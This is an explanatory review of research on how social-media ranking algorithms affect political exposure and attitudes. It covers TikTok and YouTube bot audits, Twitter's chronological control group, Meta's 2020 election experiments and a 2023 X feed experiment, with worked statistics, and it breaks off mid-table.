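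Together, these tests make public popularity an unlikely explanation. They don't rule out engagement-based ranking, which depends on what a particular viewer is likely to do rather than how many likes a video has. TikTok doesn't publish how long people watch each video. If people who watch Democratic channels tend to keep watching attacks on Democrats, out of irritation or curiosity, TikTok could have learned to show such attacks to new accounts that resemble them.

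The training videos could also have contributed. Eight of the 12 Democratic channels belonged to officeholders, while most of the Republican ones belonged to independent creators. The researchers matched the two sets on followers and likes, but people who watch officeholders may have different habits from people who watch independent creators, whatever their politics.

A survey of 1,008 TikTok users adds little. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to report an increase in content favoring their side, but they were describing changes since March 2024, a period that included Trump's victory. The team's earlier audit of YouTube is more informative because it used similar methods and found a left-leaning skew in the United States, which shows that sock-puppet audits don't automatically find a skew to the right.

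### Counting videos or accounts

Bots can collect hundreds of thousands of observations, which makes almost any difference look statistically certain if each one counts as independent evidence. The clearest demonstration is the TikTok view-count study by Ibrahim and Girmay, in which the gap in reach vanished when they compared accounts. (Ibrahim also led the *Nature* study. The view-count study used data from April 2026 and did not record anyone's feed, so its null result doesn't contradict the earlier skew.)

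In their analysis of 940 relevant videos, they had 173,050 hourly readings, or about 184 per video. Readings of the same video had a correlation of 0.98, since a video with many views at noon still has many at one o'clock. The standard formula for the effective number of independent observations is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m - 1)\rho}$$

where $n$ is the number of readings, $m$ is the number per video and $\rho$ is the correlation. This gives 173,050 / 180, or about 960, which is close to the number of videos. Those videos came from only a few dozen accounts, so even 960 is too high for comparing one side's accounts with the other's.

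To measure each test's false positive rate, the researchers shuffled the political labels among accounts 3,000 times, which removes any real effect. A sound test at the 5% level should then find a "significant" difference in about 5% of the shuffles. The test on accounts found one in 4% of them, and the test on hourly readings found one in 95%.

The unit of analysis can also change the size of an effect. The paper measures effect size with Cliff's δ, the chance that a random item from one side has the higher value minus the chance of the reverse. It describes δ as essentially unchanged, but for videos about Trump δ is 0.08 when comparing accounts and 0.40 when comparing videos. An average over videos gives more weight to accounts that post often. This is reasonable for describing what viewers encounter, but a few busy accounts can then determine the result.

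Ibrahim and colleagues based the main result of the *Nature* study on averages across bots, so it doesn't depend on treating videos as independent. Republican bots received more co-partisan content than Democratic bots in all three states. The study's regressions also allow for correlation within each bot and each week. But all the bots for one party drew their training videos from the same dozen or so channels, so the 323 runs are not independent samples of partisan taste. Running more bots trained on those channels would narrow the confidence intervals but wouldn't show whether other channels would give the same result.

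Morosini and colleagues dealt with this by resampling whole personas to calculate their intervals, so the uncertainty reflects 14 kinds of user rather than 1,120 accounts. This partly explains why some intervals are wide, such as the 14% to 70% interval for amplification of toxic posts across all accounts.

### Accounts that copy a real user

Audits of YouTube's recommendations have reached opposite conclusions. According to Ye and colleagues, Haroon and colleagues (2023) trained bots to represent five political positions and found that YouTube consistently recommended videos that matched the partisan bots' views. Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2024), who also ran the browsing-panel study of far-right viewing, found that the recommender tended to steer partisan users toward more moderate videos.

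The 2024 study *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* compared real users' viewing choices with YouTube's recommendations. For each real user, several bots first watched the same videos as the user, which gave YouTube the same history for each bot. One bot then continued with the videos the user watched next, while the others followed YouTube's recommendations according to fixed rules. If recommendations were pushing the user toward partisan videos, the bots that followed them should have watched more partisan content than the user did. On average they watched less, and the difference was largest for the heaviest partisan viewers.

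Both findings can be true of the same recommender. Suppose YouTube recommends 5 partisan videos per 100 to a blank account and 25 per 100 to an account with a partisan history. The real user with that history watches 40 per 100, because they also search for partisan videos, subscribe to channels and arrive from other websites. An audit with new accounts compares 25 with 5 and finds that training an account on partisan videos leads YouTube to recommend many more of them. A study with counterfactual bots compares 25 with 40 and finds that the user would watch fewer partisan videos if they relied on recommendations alone.

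Bots and real users also have different watch histories. A new bot may have watched only partisan videos, while a real partisan has also watched music and home repair videos. The recommender can draw on more interests for the real user, so it may recommend less politics to them even if both accounts have watched the same number of partisan videos.

As in the browsing studies, part of a user's history may come from earlier recommendations. The bots also follow a rule when choosing videos, whereas a person offered 25 partisan videos among 100 may click mostly on those 25. Duskin and colleagues cite this objection from Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West, who argued in 2023 that audits can miss amplification if they ignore how users choose among recommendations.

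The same method would be hard to use on TikTok. As Ibrahim and colleagues point out in their preprint, YouTube users mostly choose the next video themselves, while TikTok users can influence it only through their reactions to earlier ones. A TikTok user's viewing history is therefore mostly a list of recommendations, with few independent choices for the bots to leave out.

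## Experiments run inside Twitter and Meta

A platform can change the feeds of randomly chosen users and log what they see, on phones as well as desktops, while outside auditors need bots or volunteers. Twitter ran such an experiment for years to test its ranking algorithm. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, ran several with academics during the 2020 US election.

### Twitter's control group

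When Twitter introduced its ranked feed in 2016, it kept a random 1% of accounts on the chronological feed, and it later did the same with 1% of new accounts. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Belli and colleagues, 2021) compared this control group of nearly 2 million daily active accounts with a random 4% of accounts that had the ranked feed. Together the groups had about 9.3 million daily active users.

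Paired comparisons miss the effect of ranking on whom people follow. This experiment captures much of it, because users in the control group never had a ranked home feed in which to discover new accounts. (They still received personalized search results, trends and suggestions of whom to follow.)

For any set of tweets, such as everything a party's legislators wrote, the researchers counted how many users in each group saw at least one of them on a given day. A tweet counted as seen if at least half of it stayed on the screen for half a second. Amplification is then

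$$a = \frac{R_{\text{ranked}}}{4\,R_{\text{chronological}}} - 1$$

where $R$ is the number of users reached in each group, and the 4 corrects for the ranked group being four times as large. (The paper also adds small constants so that it never divides by zero.) If 8,000 users in the ranked group and 1,000 in the control group see a Labour tweet on Monday, amplification is 8,000 / 4,000 − 1 = +100%.

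This measure counts people, whereas the formula given earlier compares shares of a feed, so someone who sees one Labour tweet counts the same as someone who sees forty. The measure also has a ceiling. If 80% of the control group already sees at least one tweet from some set each day, that set's amplification can't exceed +25%.

Zero amplification is not a neutral benchmark either, because the ranked feed can increase the reach of many kinds of tweets at the same time. People with that feed spend more time on Twitter, and they see tweets that the accounts they follow have merely liked. The differences between parties are therefore more informative than the figure for any one party.

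### Parties and individual politicians

The researchers examined 3,634 accounts belonging to legislators in seven countries, from April 1 to August 15, 2020. Every major party had positive amplification, in some cases above 200%. The main center-right party had significantly more amplification than the main center-left party in the US, Japan, the UK, France, Spain and Canada. The gap was widest in Canada (43% for the Liberals and 167% for the Conservatives) and also large in the UK (112% for Labour and 176% for the Conservatives). In Germany the difference was not significant.

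Being in government doesn't explain this. The Conservatives governed the UK but were in opposition in Canada, and the results changed little when Huszár and colleagues left out top government officials in those two countries. Parties at the political extremes, such as VOX in Spain and Die Linke and the AfD in Germany, generally had less amplification than moderate parties in the same country.

The results for news were less clear. The team used about 100 million tweets with links to articles and classified each outlet's politics using ratings from two companies, AllSides and Ad Fontes. By AllSides' ratings, ranking amplified partisan outlets more than centrist ones, and the right marginally more than the left. By Ad Fontes' ratings, the most left-wing outlets had relatively low amplification (10.5%), and neutral outlets had significantly less than the remaining categories. The companies mostly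 agree about right-wing outlets, but Ad Fontes rates many left-leaning ones as more neutral than AllSides does. Amplification was much lower for news outlets than for parties, possibly because of the ceiling, since most active users probably see a link to some news outlet every day whichever feed they have.

The researchers found no significant association between party and amplification when they compared individual politicians in the US, the UK and Canada. Compared with the chronological feed, the ranked feed increased some politicians' reach by up to 400% and reduced others'.

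This doesn't contradict the party results. An invented example has two politicians in each party, and groups of equal size so that no correction is needed. In the chronological feed, each politician reaches 100 people, and in the ranked feed, each reaches 200. All four therefore have the same individual amplification, +100%. But their audiences overlap differently:

| | Reached by the party, chronological | Reached by the party, ranked | Party amplification |
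|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 200 (no shared readers) | 300 (100 shared) | +50% |
| Right | 150 (50 shared) | 400 (no shared readers) | +167% |

Here the ranker shows the two left-wing politicians to many of the same people, but shows the two right-wing politicians to separate audiences. A user is therefore more likely to see someone from the right-wing party, even though neither right-wing politician reaches more people than either left-wing one.

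A few famous members can have a similar effect. Suppose nine backbenchers each go from 10 readers to 15 (+50%) and their leader goes from 1,000 to 3,000 (+200%). If nobody reads more than one of them, the party gains 188%, while its typical member gains 50%. The test on individual politicians is also weak when members of the same party vary as much as those in the study did, so it can't show that party makes no difference.

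The party figures measure exposure, and in six of seven countries ranking made people more likely to see something from the right. The individual figures are better evidence on whether Twitter treated a politician differently because of party, and they show no sign that it did.

Huszár and colleagues suggest that parties' different strategies on Twitter might explain the gap, but they didn't test this. In the 2023 data, Efstratiou and colleagues linked the gains of right-leaning accounts to agitating tweets and to Elon Musk's attention. Agitating tweets might also explain the older result, but a boost for the owner's contacts can't, because Musk didn't own Twitter in 2020.

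The experiment has two other weaknesses. People in the control group saw tweets that users of the ranked feed had retweeted, which probably makes the estimates too low. Twitter also used differences between the groups to improve its ranker, so the ranked feed kept changing, partly because of the experiment.

### Three changes to the Facebook feed

The US 2020 Facebook and Instagram Election Study measured both exposure and attitudes, whereas Twitter's experiment measured only exposure. Meta placed invitations at the top of people's feeds in August and September 2020. According to Iyer, the invitations reached 14.6 million Facebook users, of whom 193,880 (1.3%) agreed to take part. Meta then changed the feeds of randomly chosen participants from September 24 to December 23, and the researchers surveyed them before and after the November 3 election.

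Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) tested a chronological feed for their paper *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* Their samples were about 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram, according to the Princeton School of Public and International Affairs (2023). The project's own summary, the NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), gives these changes in what people saw:

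| Type of content | Facebook: average share | Facebook: change in chronological feed | Instagram: average share | Instagram: change in chronological feed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 13.5% | +15.2% | 5.3% | +4.8% |
| From untrustworthy sources | 2.6% | +68.8% | 1.3% | +22.1% |
| Uncivil | 3.2% | −43% | 1.6% | no decrease |

Facebook's ranking raised the share of uncivil posts, as Twitter's did in the paired studies, but lowered the shares of political posts and of posts from untrustworthy sources. Whether the algorithm promoted "bad" content in 2020 therefore depends on which of the last two rows is used as the measure.

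Participants with the chronological feed also used the platforms less. They spent 37% more time per day than the average US monthly user, while those with the ranked feed spent 73% more, so the drop was about 21% (1.37 / 1.73 = 0.79). Iyer gives the drop as 73%, apparently by misreading the ranked-feed figure. The chronological group spent some of the freed time on other apps, including TikTok and YouTube.

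The table shows each category's share of the feed, so the number of posts people saw also depends on how much time they spent. If that number fell in proportion to their time on the platform, they saw about 9% fewer political posts (0.79 × 1.152 = 0.91), although politics filled more of the feed. They would also have seen about 34% more posts from untrustworthy sources and 55% fewer uncivil posts. The true figures may differ, because people could well scroll faster through a feed that interests them less.

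Chronological order may also be a poor baseline for Facebook. A commentary at Tech Policy Press points out that a chronological feed there draws on every post from every group and page a user has joined or followed, with no penalty for accounts that post constantly. Facebook built that pool of posts for a ranked feed, and a person who had always had a chronological feed might have joined fewer groups.

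In a companion experiment, researchers removed all reshared posts from participants' Facebook feeds. This cut the share of political content by nearly 20%, political news by more than half and content from untrustworthy sources by 30.6%. Participants clicked and reacted less, and they clicked less on partisan news sources. They also spent about 5% less time on Facebook, going from 73% to 64% above the national average.

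Removing reshares also reduces exposure to reliable news. Guess explained when the papers came out that most of the political news in people's feeds arrives through reshares, and that trustworthy sources are more common in reshares than untrustworthy ones. Participants without reshares knew less about the news by the end of the experiment.

*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) tested the idea of the echo chamber, in which people hear mostly from their own side, with 23,377 Facebook users. For half of them, Meta moved down everything from friends, pages and groups that its software classified as sharing the user's politics, including nonpolitical posts. Meta made the demotion as strong as it could without nearly emptying some people's feeds.

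The average participant in the comparison group saw 267 posts a day, 143 of them from like-minded sources. The average participant in the treated group saw 255, with 92 from like-minded sources. The treatment reduced the like-minded share by 0.77 standard deviations (95% interval 0.75 to 0.80). A technical fault weakened the treatment on November 2 and 3, the day before the election and election day, but it was otherwise steady.

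Uncivil posts fell from 3.15% to 2.81% of the feed, and posts from repeat sources of misinformation fell from 0.76% to 0.55%. Political content fell slightly, by 0.05 SD (0.03 to 0.08). Time on Facebook did not change significantly (−0.02 SD; −0.050 to 0.004).

All three papers report the same source mix for the default feed, so their effects on it can go in one table:

| Facebook feed | Like-minded sources | Opposing sources | All other sources | Time on Facebook |
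|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default ranking | 53.7% | 20.7% | 25.6% | |
| Chronological | 48.1% | 18.7% | 33.2% | −21% |
| Without reshares | 51.1% | 19.7% | 29.2% | −5% |
| Like-minded sources demoted | 36.2% | 27.9% | 35.9% | no significant change |

The chronological feed reduced posts from both political sides. Even the experiment that directly targeted like-minded sources replaced more of their posts with posts from politically mixed sources than with posts from opposing ones. Participants also partly resisted the change by reacting to a larger share of the like-minded posts they still saw and a smaller share of the opposing posts.

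### What the surveys found

None of the three experiments detected an effect on affective polarization. The chronological feed also did not significantly change users' positions on issues, political knowledge or reported political participation. Removing reshares did not detectably change users' political opinions, trust in the media or belief that the election was legitimate.

Nyhan and colleagues preregistered eight main attitude measures, including affective polarization, ideological extremity and belief in false claims that favored the participant's own party. Seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 SD of zero, and they could rule out effects larger than 0.1 SD in either direction (2.5 points on the 100-point scale in the earlier example).

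The remaining estimate was that participants' votes and views of the candidates were 0.056 SD *more* consistent with their ideology (range 0.001 to 0.111). It wasn't significant after a correction for the number of tests, and one such result among eight outcomes is not surprising. But if it is real, demoting like-minded posts made people slightly more partisan in their choices.

The researchers also tested whether some groups reacted differently, such as strong ideologues or people who had seen the most political content before the study. None of their 272 planned subgroup estimates was significant after correction. So the average effect of zero probably doesn't hide a large effect on one of these groups, although estimates for small groups are less precise.

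*Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* reports a fourth experiment from the same election. The experiment gave users on both platforms about 70% less exposure to pages, groups and accounts that repeatedly published false claims. This had no measurable effect on their attitudes, even among those who had previously seen a lot of such content.

These results are strong evidence against the simple theory that a few months of a different feed would noticeably reduce Americans' dislike of the other party. Meta changed the feeds itself, so the results didn't depend on participants remembering to choose a setting. Insensitive surveys are also an unlikely explanation for the lack of change, because the surveys detected a loss of news knowledge in the reshares experiment, at least in the unweighted sample.

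One reason for the null results may be that little of the changed content was political. In the like-minded experiment, the treatment removed about 51 like-minded posts a day. Political posts made up 6.9% of what the median Facebook user saw and 13.5% of the average participant's feed. If like-minded posts were about as political as the rest, the treatment removed between three and seven political posts a day. Participants could still hear about politics from television, friends and the rest of the internet in the last weeks of a presidential campaign. Nyhan and colleagues give much the same explanation, and add that political persuasion is difficult even in favorable conditions.

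Effects may also have cancelled out, because the chronological feed changed many things at once. For example, if seeing fewer uncivil posts had lowered affective polarization by 0.04 SD and seeing more posts from untrustworthy sources had raised it by 0.04 SD, the experiment would have found no overall change, even though both kinds of content mattered. Testing the effect of one kind of content requires changing only that kind, as later experiments on X tried to do with hostile posts.

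The direction of the change could matter too. The like-minded experiment only reduced like-minded content, for ethical reasons, and the researchers had arranged to stop it before the election if it affected participants' welfare much more than expected. Nyhan and colleagues note that increasing such content might do more harm than reducing it does good. Three months also cannot undo years of earlier use. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a ranking algorithm's effects can persist after a researcher turns it off, for example because people keep following accounts it led them to.

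The participants may also have been unusual. Nearly 99% of people who saw the invitation declined or ignored it, and those who accepted used Facebook far more than average. In the like-minded experiment, 51% had a college degree. The researchers weighted the attitude results to match the wider population of users, but weighting can only correct for measured traits.

### Meta's emergency changes

*Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) points out that Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to the Facebook feed around the election, meant to limit the spread of false claims about voter fraud. The chronological-feed paper didn't report these changes, even though they altered the ranked feed, its comparison condition, partway through the experiment.

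To estimate how much this mattered, Bagchi and colleagues used another dataset from Meta, which counts views of news links across Facebook. The share of views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24% from November 3, 2020, to March 8, 2021. Guess and colleagues had found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one (the same gap as the +68.8% above, which uses the ranked feed as the baseline). Bagchi and colleagues argue that a considerable part of this gap may come from the emergency changes, and that readers could wrongly conclude that Facebook's usual algorithm reduces misinformation.

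A rough calculation shows how much the emergency changes could have widened the gap between the feeds. If the untrustworthy share of the chronological feed is set at 100, the ranked feed averaged 59.1, a gap of 41%. The emergency period covered 51 of the experiment's 91 days. If the changes cut the ranked feed's share by 24% on those days and did not affect the chronological feed, the usual ranker would have averaged 59.1 / (0.44 + 0.56 × 0.76), or about 68, for a gap of 32%. If the cut had applied throughout the experiment, the usual ranker would have averaged about 78, for a gap of 22%.

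On these assumptions, the ranked feed still has less untrustworthy content than the chronological one, but up to half of the advantage comes from temporary measures. The assumptions are uncertain. Bagchi and colleagues rated news outlets by factual accuracy, while Guess and colleagues counted every post from any source with at least two reports of misinformation against it. The 24% is a change over time, not an experimental result, so shifts in the news could have contributed to it. The dates of most of the 63 changes aren't public, so some may have taken effect before November 3. If so, this calculation understates how much untrustworthy content the usual ranker shows.

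Guess and colleagues had acknowledged in their paper that a different ranking system might have given different results. This caveat is a fair defense of the experiment, which correctly compares a chronological feed with whatever Facebook was showing everyone else that autumn. It is a weaker defense of general conclusions about "the algorithm", because readers could not have known from the paper that the ranker had changed during the study.

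The objection is weaker for the results on attitudes. The project ran its post-election surveys in November and December, after the drop had begun, so people in the comparison group may have had a milder feed than usual when they answered. A comparison with the ordinary ranker could have given a different result. But the reshares and like-minded experiments also found no effect on attitudes, and in those experiments both groups had ranked feeds, so the emergency changes presumably affected both.

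Facebook has since changed its ranking much more. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) tracked 40 news organizations and found that reactions to their posts fell by 78% between 2021 and 2024, while reactions to 21 non-news pages rose. Meta deliberately showed people less news in those years and reversed the policy in 2025. The 2020 estimates of how ranking changes the amount of political content people see therefore describe a feed that Facebook no longer runs.

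### How independent the studies were

Only a platform can run experiments like these, which gives it influence over what researchers learn. In the 2020 project, the academics proposed the questions, and Meta could reject a design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons. The academic lead authors had the final say over the analysis and the text. They registered their plans before they had data and took no money from Meta, which publicly committed not to require its approval before publication.

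Meta did pay for the research itself, including recruitment, data collection and participants' fees, according to *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, another paper from the project. Meta's staff worked on the code and were co-authors. The academics received data on Facebook's whole user base only as totals. Other researchers can apply to analyze de-identified records from the experiments through an archive at the University of Michigan.

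The project appointed an outside observer, Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin-Madison. Iyer quotes Wagner as concluding that Meta "set the agenda in ways that affected the overall independence of the researchers", but also that the studies were rigorous and carefully checked. Both can be true, since advance registration makes it hard to bury an unwelcome result. It can't reveal which experiments the academics never thought to propose because they knew too little about Meta's systems.

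The emergency changes illustrate this problem. The academics committed to an analysis in advance, but Meta made no such commitment about its ranking algorithm. Bagchi and colleagues warn that a company could improve its algorithm while it knows researchers are watching. They don't show that Meta made the changes for that reason, and the tense election is enough to explain them, but an outsider would struggle to tell which was the real reason.

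Twitter had more formal control over its study than Meta had over the academics' papers. The researchers were all Twitter employees except one, who was a paid consultant. They wrote down their hypotheses in advance but did not publish them. They could not submit the paper without approval from Twitter's public policy, investor relations, legal and communications staff. Huszár and colleagues report that these reviewers asked for no changes and that they knew of no paper the company had ever blocked. Earlier in the project, staff outside the team had improved the study by suggesting that it cover countries beyond the US and the UK and by questioning its reliance on a single set of media ratings.

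Outsiders could request only aggregate data from the Twitter study. In a 2021 blog post, Twitter conceded that researchers would ideally have the raw data, but said sharing it without compromising users' privacy was extremely difficult. The company said it was finalizing a partnership that would let third parties reproduce studies like this one.

Critics depend on the platforms too. Bagchi and colleagues could test the chronological-feed result only because Meta had given them access to its data on links, and they note that Meta had not updated that dataset since 2022. Gauthier and colleagues didn't need X's cooperation because they paid people to use one of the two feeds that X already offered every user.

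## Switching X's ranking on and off

Gauthier and colleagues ran their experiment in the summer of 2023, the year after Elon Musk bought Twitter and the year before he endorsed Donald Trump. Earlier experiments on attitudes had only taken ranking away from people who were used to it. This one also switched ranking on for people who had been using the chronological feed.

The survey company YouGov recruited US residents who used X at least several times a month. Of the 6,043 who finished a first survey, 4,965 also finished a second one about seven weeks later, and they form the main sample. Between the surveys, a random half had to use X's ranked feed and the other half its chronological feed. Participants earned $2.50 for keeping to the assigned feed and completing the second survey.

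Before the experiment, 3,759 of them (76%) had used the ranked feed, which is X's default, and 1,206 (24%) had used the chronological one. The researchers analyzed these groups separately within one regression:

$$Y = \alpha + \beta_1\,(C_{\text{before}} \times R_{\text{assigned}}) + \beta_2\,(R_{\text{before}} \times C_{\text{assigned}}) + \beta_3\,R_{\text{before}} + \dots$$

Here $Y$ is an outcome such as an opinion, $C$ and $R$ stand for the chronological and ranked feeds (1 if the label applies to the person, otherwise 0), and the dots stand for controls such as age and education. The effect of switching ranking on is $\beta_1$, which compares people who moved from the chronological feed to the ranked one with people who stayed on the chronological feed. The effect of switching it off is $\beta_2$. Both are intention-to-treat effects. The coefficient $\beta_3$ compares people who stayed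 on the ranked feed with people who stayed on the chronological one, but it isn't an experimental effect because those people chose their own feeds.

### What the ranked feed contained

Some participants also ran a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds (784 people at the first survey and 599 at the second). The language model Llama 3 then labeled 268,532 posts from each feed:

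| Share of posts | Chronological | Ranked | Adjusted change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% | +2.9 points |
| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% | +1.0 |
| From conservative activists | 8.4% | 11.0% | +2.8 |
| From liberal activists | 12.9% | 16.1% | +3.1 |
| From news outlets | 26.7% | 11.3% | −15.5 |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% | +9.1 |

(The adjusted change compares the two feeds of the same person at the same survey, so it doesn't exactly match the difference between the columns.)

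By the formula given earlier, ranking amplified conservative posts by 19.9% and liberal posts by 3.1%. But liberal posts still outnumbered conservative ones, by 2.2 to 1 in the chronological feed and 1.9 to 1 in the ranked feed, probably in large part because the sample was 46% Democrats and 21% Republicans. "The algorithm amplifies conservative content" is therefore a comparison of the ranked feed with the chronological one, and doesn't mean that the average participant saw mostly conservative posts.

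Among political posts, the conservative share rose from 5.4% to 9.3% for Democrats and from 52.4% to 54.2% for Republicans and independents. Morosini and colleagues found a similar pattern with automated accounts in late 2024, and they interpret an increase for every kind of user as a general boost rather than personalization. That interpretation doesn't fit the activists' posts in the 2023 data, where ranking gave the larger boost to activists on the user's own side for both groups.

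The biggest political change was the loss of news. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), a collection of outside experts' reactions, Celia Díaz Catalán of the Complutense University of Madrid says that the algorithm silences traditional media and that more radical voices take their place. The table only partly supports this, because entertainment accounts gained more than activists did. Some of the loss comes from the choice of baseline, since news outlets post so often.

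Engagement probably explains much of what the ranking promoted. The median post in the ranked feed had 933 likes, compared with 40 in the chronological feed. Walter Quattrociocchi of Sapienza University in Rome, another of the experts, argues that X promoted engaging political posts, which in this setting happened to be more conservative. If so, the same ranker could favor the left in another country. The experiment can't test this because it didn't examine why the ranker promoted particular posts.

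### What changed in people's opinions

The second survey asked participants which policy issues mattered most to them and what they thought of the criminal investigations into Trump and the war in Ukraine. In the first four rows below, a positive number is a shift to the right (or, for Ukraine, towards the Kremlin's position):

| Outcome, in SD units | Switching on | Switching off |
|---|---|---|
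| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 (p = 0.016) | +0.04 (p = 0.150) |
| Trump investigations unacceptable | +0.08 (p = 0.026) | 0.00 (p = 0.992) |
| Pro-Kremlin views on Ukraine | +0.12 (p = 0.007) | +0.01 (p = 0.773) |
| All policy and news questions combined | +0.12 (p = 0.004) | +0.02 (p = 0.453) |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 (p = 0.824) | 0.00 (p = 0.883) |
| Engagement with X | +0.14 (p = 0.014) | −0.06 (p = 0.081) |

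The combined index is the best single result because it replaces several tests with one. Its 95% interval for switching the ranking on runs from 0.04 to 0.21, so the true effect could be anywhere from negligible to nearly twice the estimate. Philine Widmer, one of the researchers, told Dolan (2026) in *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right* that these are "small effects by Cohen's conventions" but appeared after only seven weeks.

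25.2% of the people who moved to the ranked feed considered the Trump investigations unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed, a difference of about one person in eighteen. The effect was larger for the harsher criticisms, which fewer people agreed with, so it may have come mainly from people who already supported Trump.

Republicans and independents seem to account for the shift, while Democrats' opinions hardly changed. The researchers warn that their sample of 1,206 people is too small to test such differences between parties reliably. If the pattern is real, exposure alone does not easily explain it, since ranking raised the conservative share of political posts more for Democrats than for the others. The researchers attribute the pattern to Republicans and independents being more receptive to conservative messages.

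The null result for affective polarization is weaker evidence about Republicans than its narrow interval, roughly −0.04 to 0.03 SD, suggests. The measure covers only 3,337 people, presumably because independents have no party of their own to compare with the other side. Of the people covered, 2,278 were Democrats, whose opinions barely changed on anything.

Gauthier and colleagues think that feelings about the parties may be too rigid to shift in a few weeks. Those feelings can't be completely rigid, because a separate experiment that moved hostile posts up or down in X's ranked feed changed affective polarization. Surveys of individuals could also miss changes in how a whole platform divides into camps. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) modeled a platform-wide switch to a chronological feed and found that the debate became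 less segregated. That result depends on a model of how users behave, so it doesn't contradict the survey result.

### Compliance and dropouts

Not everyone kept to the assigned feed. In the second survey, 85% reported using it always or most of the time, and among those who ran the browser extension, 89% were on the right feed. Suppose that everyone else used the opposite feed throughout. The effect on people who complied would then be about 0.124 / (0.85 − 0.15) = 0.18 SD. (The researchers describe their own adjusted estimates as very similar to the unadjusted ones.)

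Dropouts could bias the result in either direction. About 22% of the people who finished the first survey didn't finish the second. The dropout rate was almost the same for the two assigned feeds, but slightly higher among people who had to change feeds (22.7%) than among those who kept their usual one (20.9%). If more liberals than conservatives dropped out of the group assigned to the ranked feed, the people left in it would look more conservative even if nobody had changed their mind.

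To check this, the researchers calculated Lee bounds. This method removes people from the group with fewer dropouts until the same share of each group remains. It does this twice, once removing the people with the highest scores and once removing those with the lowest. The two results give a range for the effect after accounting for selective dropout. They concluded that dropouts did not drive their findings, which is plausible given how close the dropout rates were.

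### Followed accounts

With ranking switched off, people saw more posts from both liberal and conservative news outlets and fewer from liberal activists. But their opinions didn't change, just as opinions hadn't changed when Meta gave people chronological feeds in 2020.

Gauthier and colleagues propose that the reason is that the ranked feed changes whom people follow. It shows users conservative activists they don't yet follow, and some users follow them. When these users later return to the chronological feed, they still see the activists' posts because they still follow them.

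The researchers collected the lists of accounts that 2,387 participants followed at the end of the experiment. Switching the ranking on increased how much participants followed conservative activists by 0.18 SD (interval 0.05 to 0.32) and had no detectable effect on how much they followed liberal activists or news outlets. Switching it off had no significant effect on any of these.

The paper also gives the effect in percentage points, as a rise from 8.0% to 11.7% in the chance of following any conservative account. This description is probably wrong, and the figures are more likely to be the average share of conservative accounts among those each person followed. The reported interval is too narrow for a yes-or-no measure in groups of 286 and 270 people. Activists also wrote 21.5% of the posts in the chronological feeds, which would be hard to explain if only about an eighth of users followed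 any activist. If the figures are average shares, someone who followed 200 accounts, 16 of them conservative, would have added about eight more conservative accounts in seven weeks.

The best evidence for the mechanism comes from the chronological feeds of people who had switched to ranking. The extension saved both feeds regardless of which one a person was using, so the researchers could see what these participants would have found if they had switched back. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9.0 percentage points higher in their chronological feeds than in those of people who had stayed on the chronological feed throughout (interval 2.6 to 15.5). Ranking can't have put those posts there directly. No such difference existed at the first survey, before anyone had changed feeds.

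This could be enough to produce the asymmetry. For a given person on a given day, the ranked feed has 2.9 points more conservative posts than the chronological one. Switching ranking on adds those 2.9 points and, over the following weeks, up to 9.0 more through newly followed accounts, for a total of about 12. Switching it off removes only the 2.9. If opinions moved in proportion, switching off would shift the combined index by about −0.03 SD, which is at the edge of the range consistent with the data and too small for this experiment to detect. The calculation favors this explanation, because followed accounts supply only part of the ranked feed. The estimate of 9.0 is also uncertain, since only 599 people ran the extension at the end and probably about 150 of them had started on the chronological feed.

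It is unclear why the ranked feed led people to follow more conservative activists but not more liberal ones, since it promoted both about equally in percentage points. The order of events is also unclear, because the experiment measured follows and opinions only at the end. A user might follow a conservative activist first and then change opinion, or might change opinion because of posts in the ranked feed and then follow people who agree.

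### Testing the asymmetry

The effect of switching the ranking on was statistically significant and the effect of switching it off was not, but that alone doesn't show that the two effects differ in size. For engagement, for example, only one of the two effects was significant, but the estimates of +0.14 and −0.06 are close enough in size, given their errors, that the true effects could be equal and opposite.

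The researchers include formal tests of symmetry in their supplement, and a rough version needs only the published estimates. If the two switches had equal and opposite effects, $\beta_1 + \beta_2$ would be zero. For the combined index, the estimates are 0.124 and 0.017, with standard errors of about 0.043 and 0.023:

$$z = \frac{0.124 + 0.017}{\sqrt{0.043^2 + 0.023^2}} \approx 2.9$$

If the effects were equal and opposite, a value at least this far from zero would turn up in only about four experiments in a thousand. So the asymmetry is unlikely to be noise, at least if the comparison was planned in advance.

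The public record doesn't settle whether the researchers had planned to split participants by the feed they had used before. *Social Media, Well-being, and Political Attitudes* (Hodler, 2023), the registration of the plan, describes one group on the ranked feed and another on the chronological feed, but doesn't mention that split. The split matters because a simple comparison of everyone assigned to each feed would average the two effects in proportion to the number of people, giving roughly 0.24 × 0.124 − 0.76 × 0.017 = 0.017 SD, with a standard error of about 0.02. The main result would then have been that X's ranking had no detectable effect on political opinions.

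Part of the registration is not public, so the researchers may well have planned the split. It is also an obvious split, because starting to use a ranker and giving one up are different treatments. Still, Widmer told Dolan that the team had not expected the effects to be so one-sided, and an unexpected difference between subgroups deserves more caution than a predicted one. The estimate for switching the ranking on comes from 1,206 people, in groups of 626 and 580, and nobody has yet replicated it.

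The averages in all four groups give another way to look at persistence:

| | Stayed chronological | Switched to ranked | Stayed ranked | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
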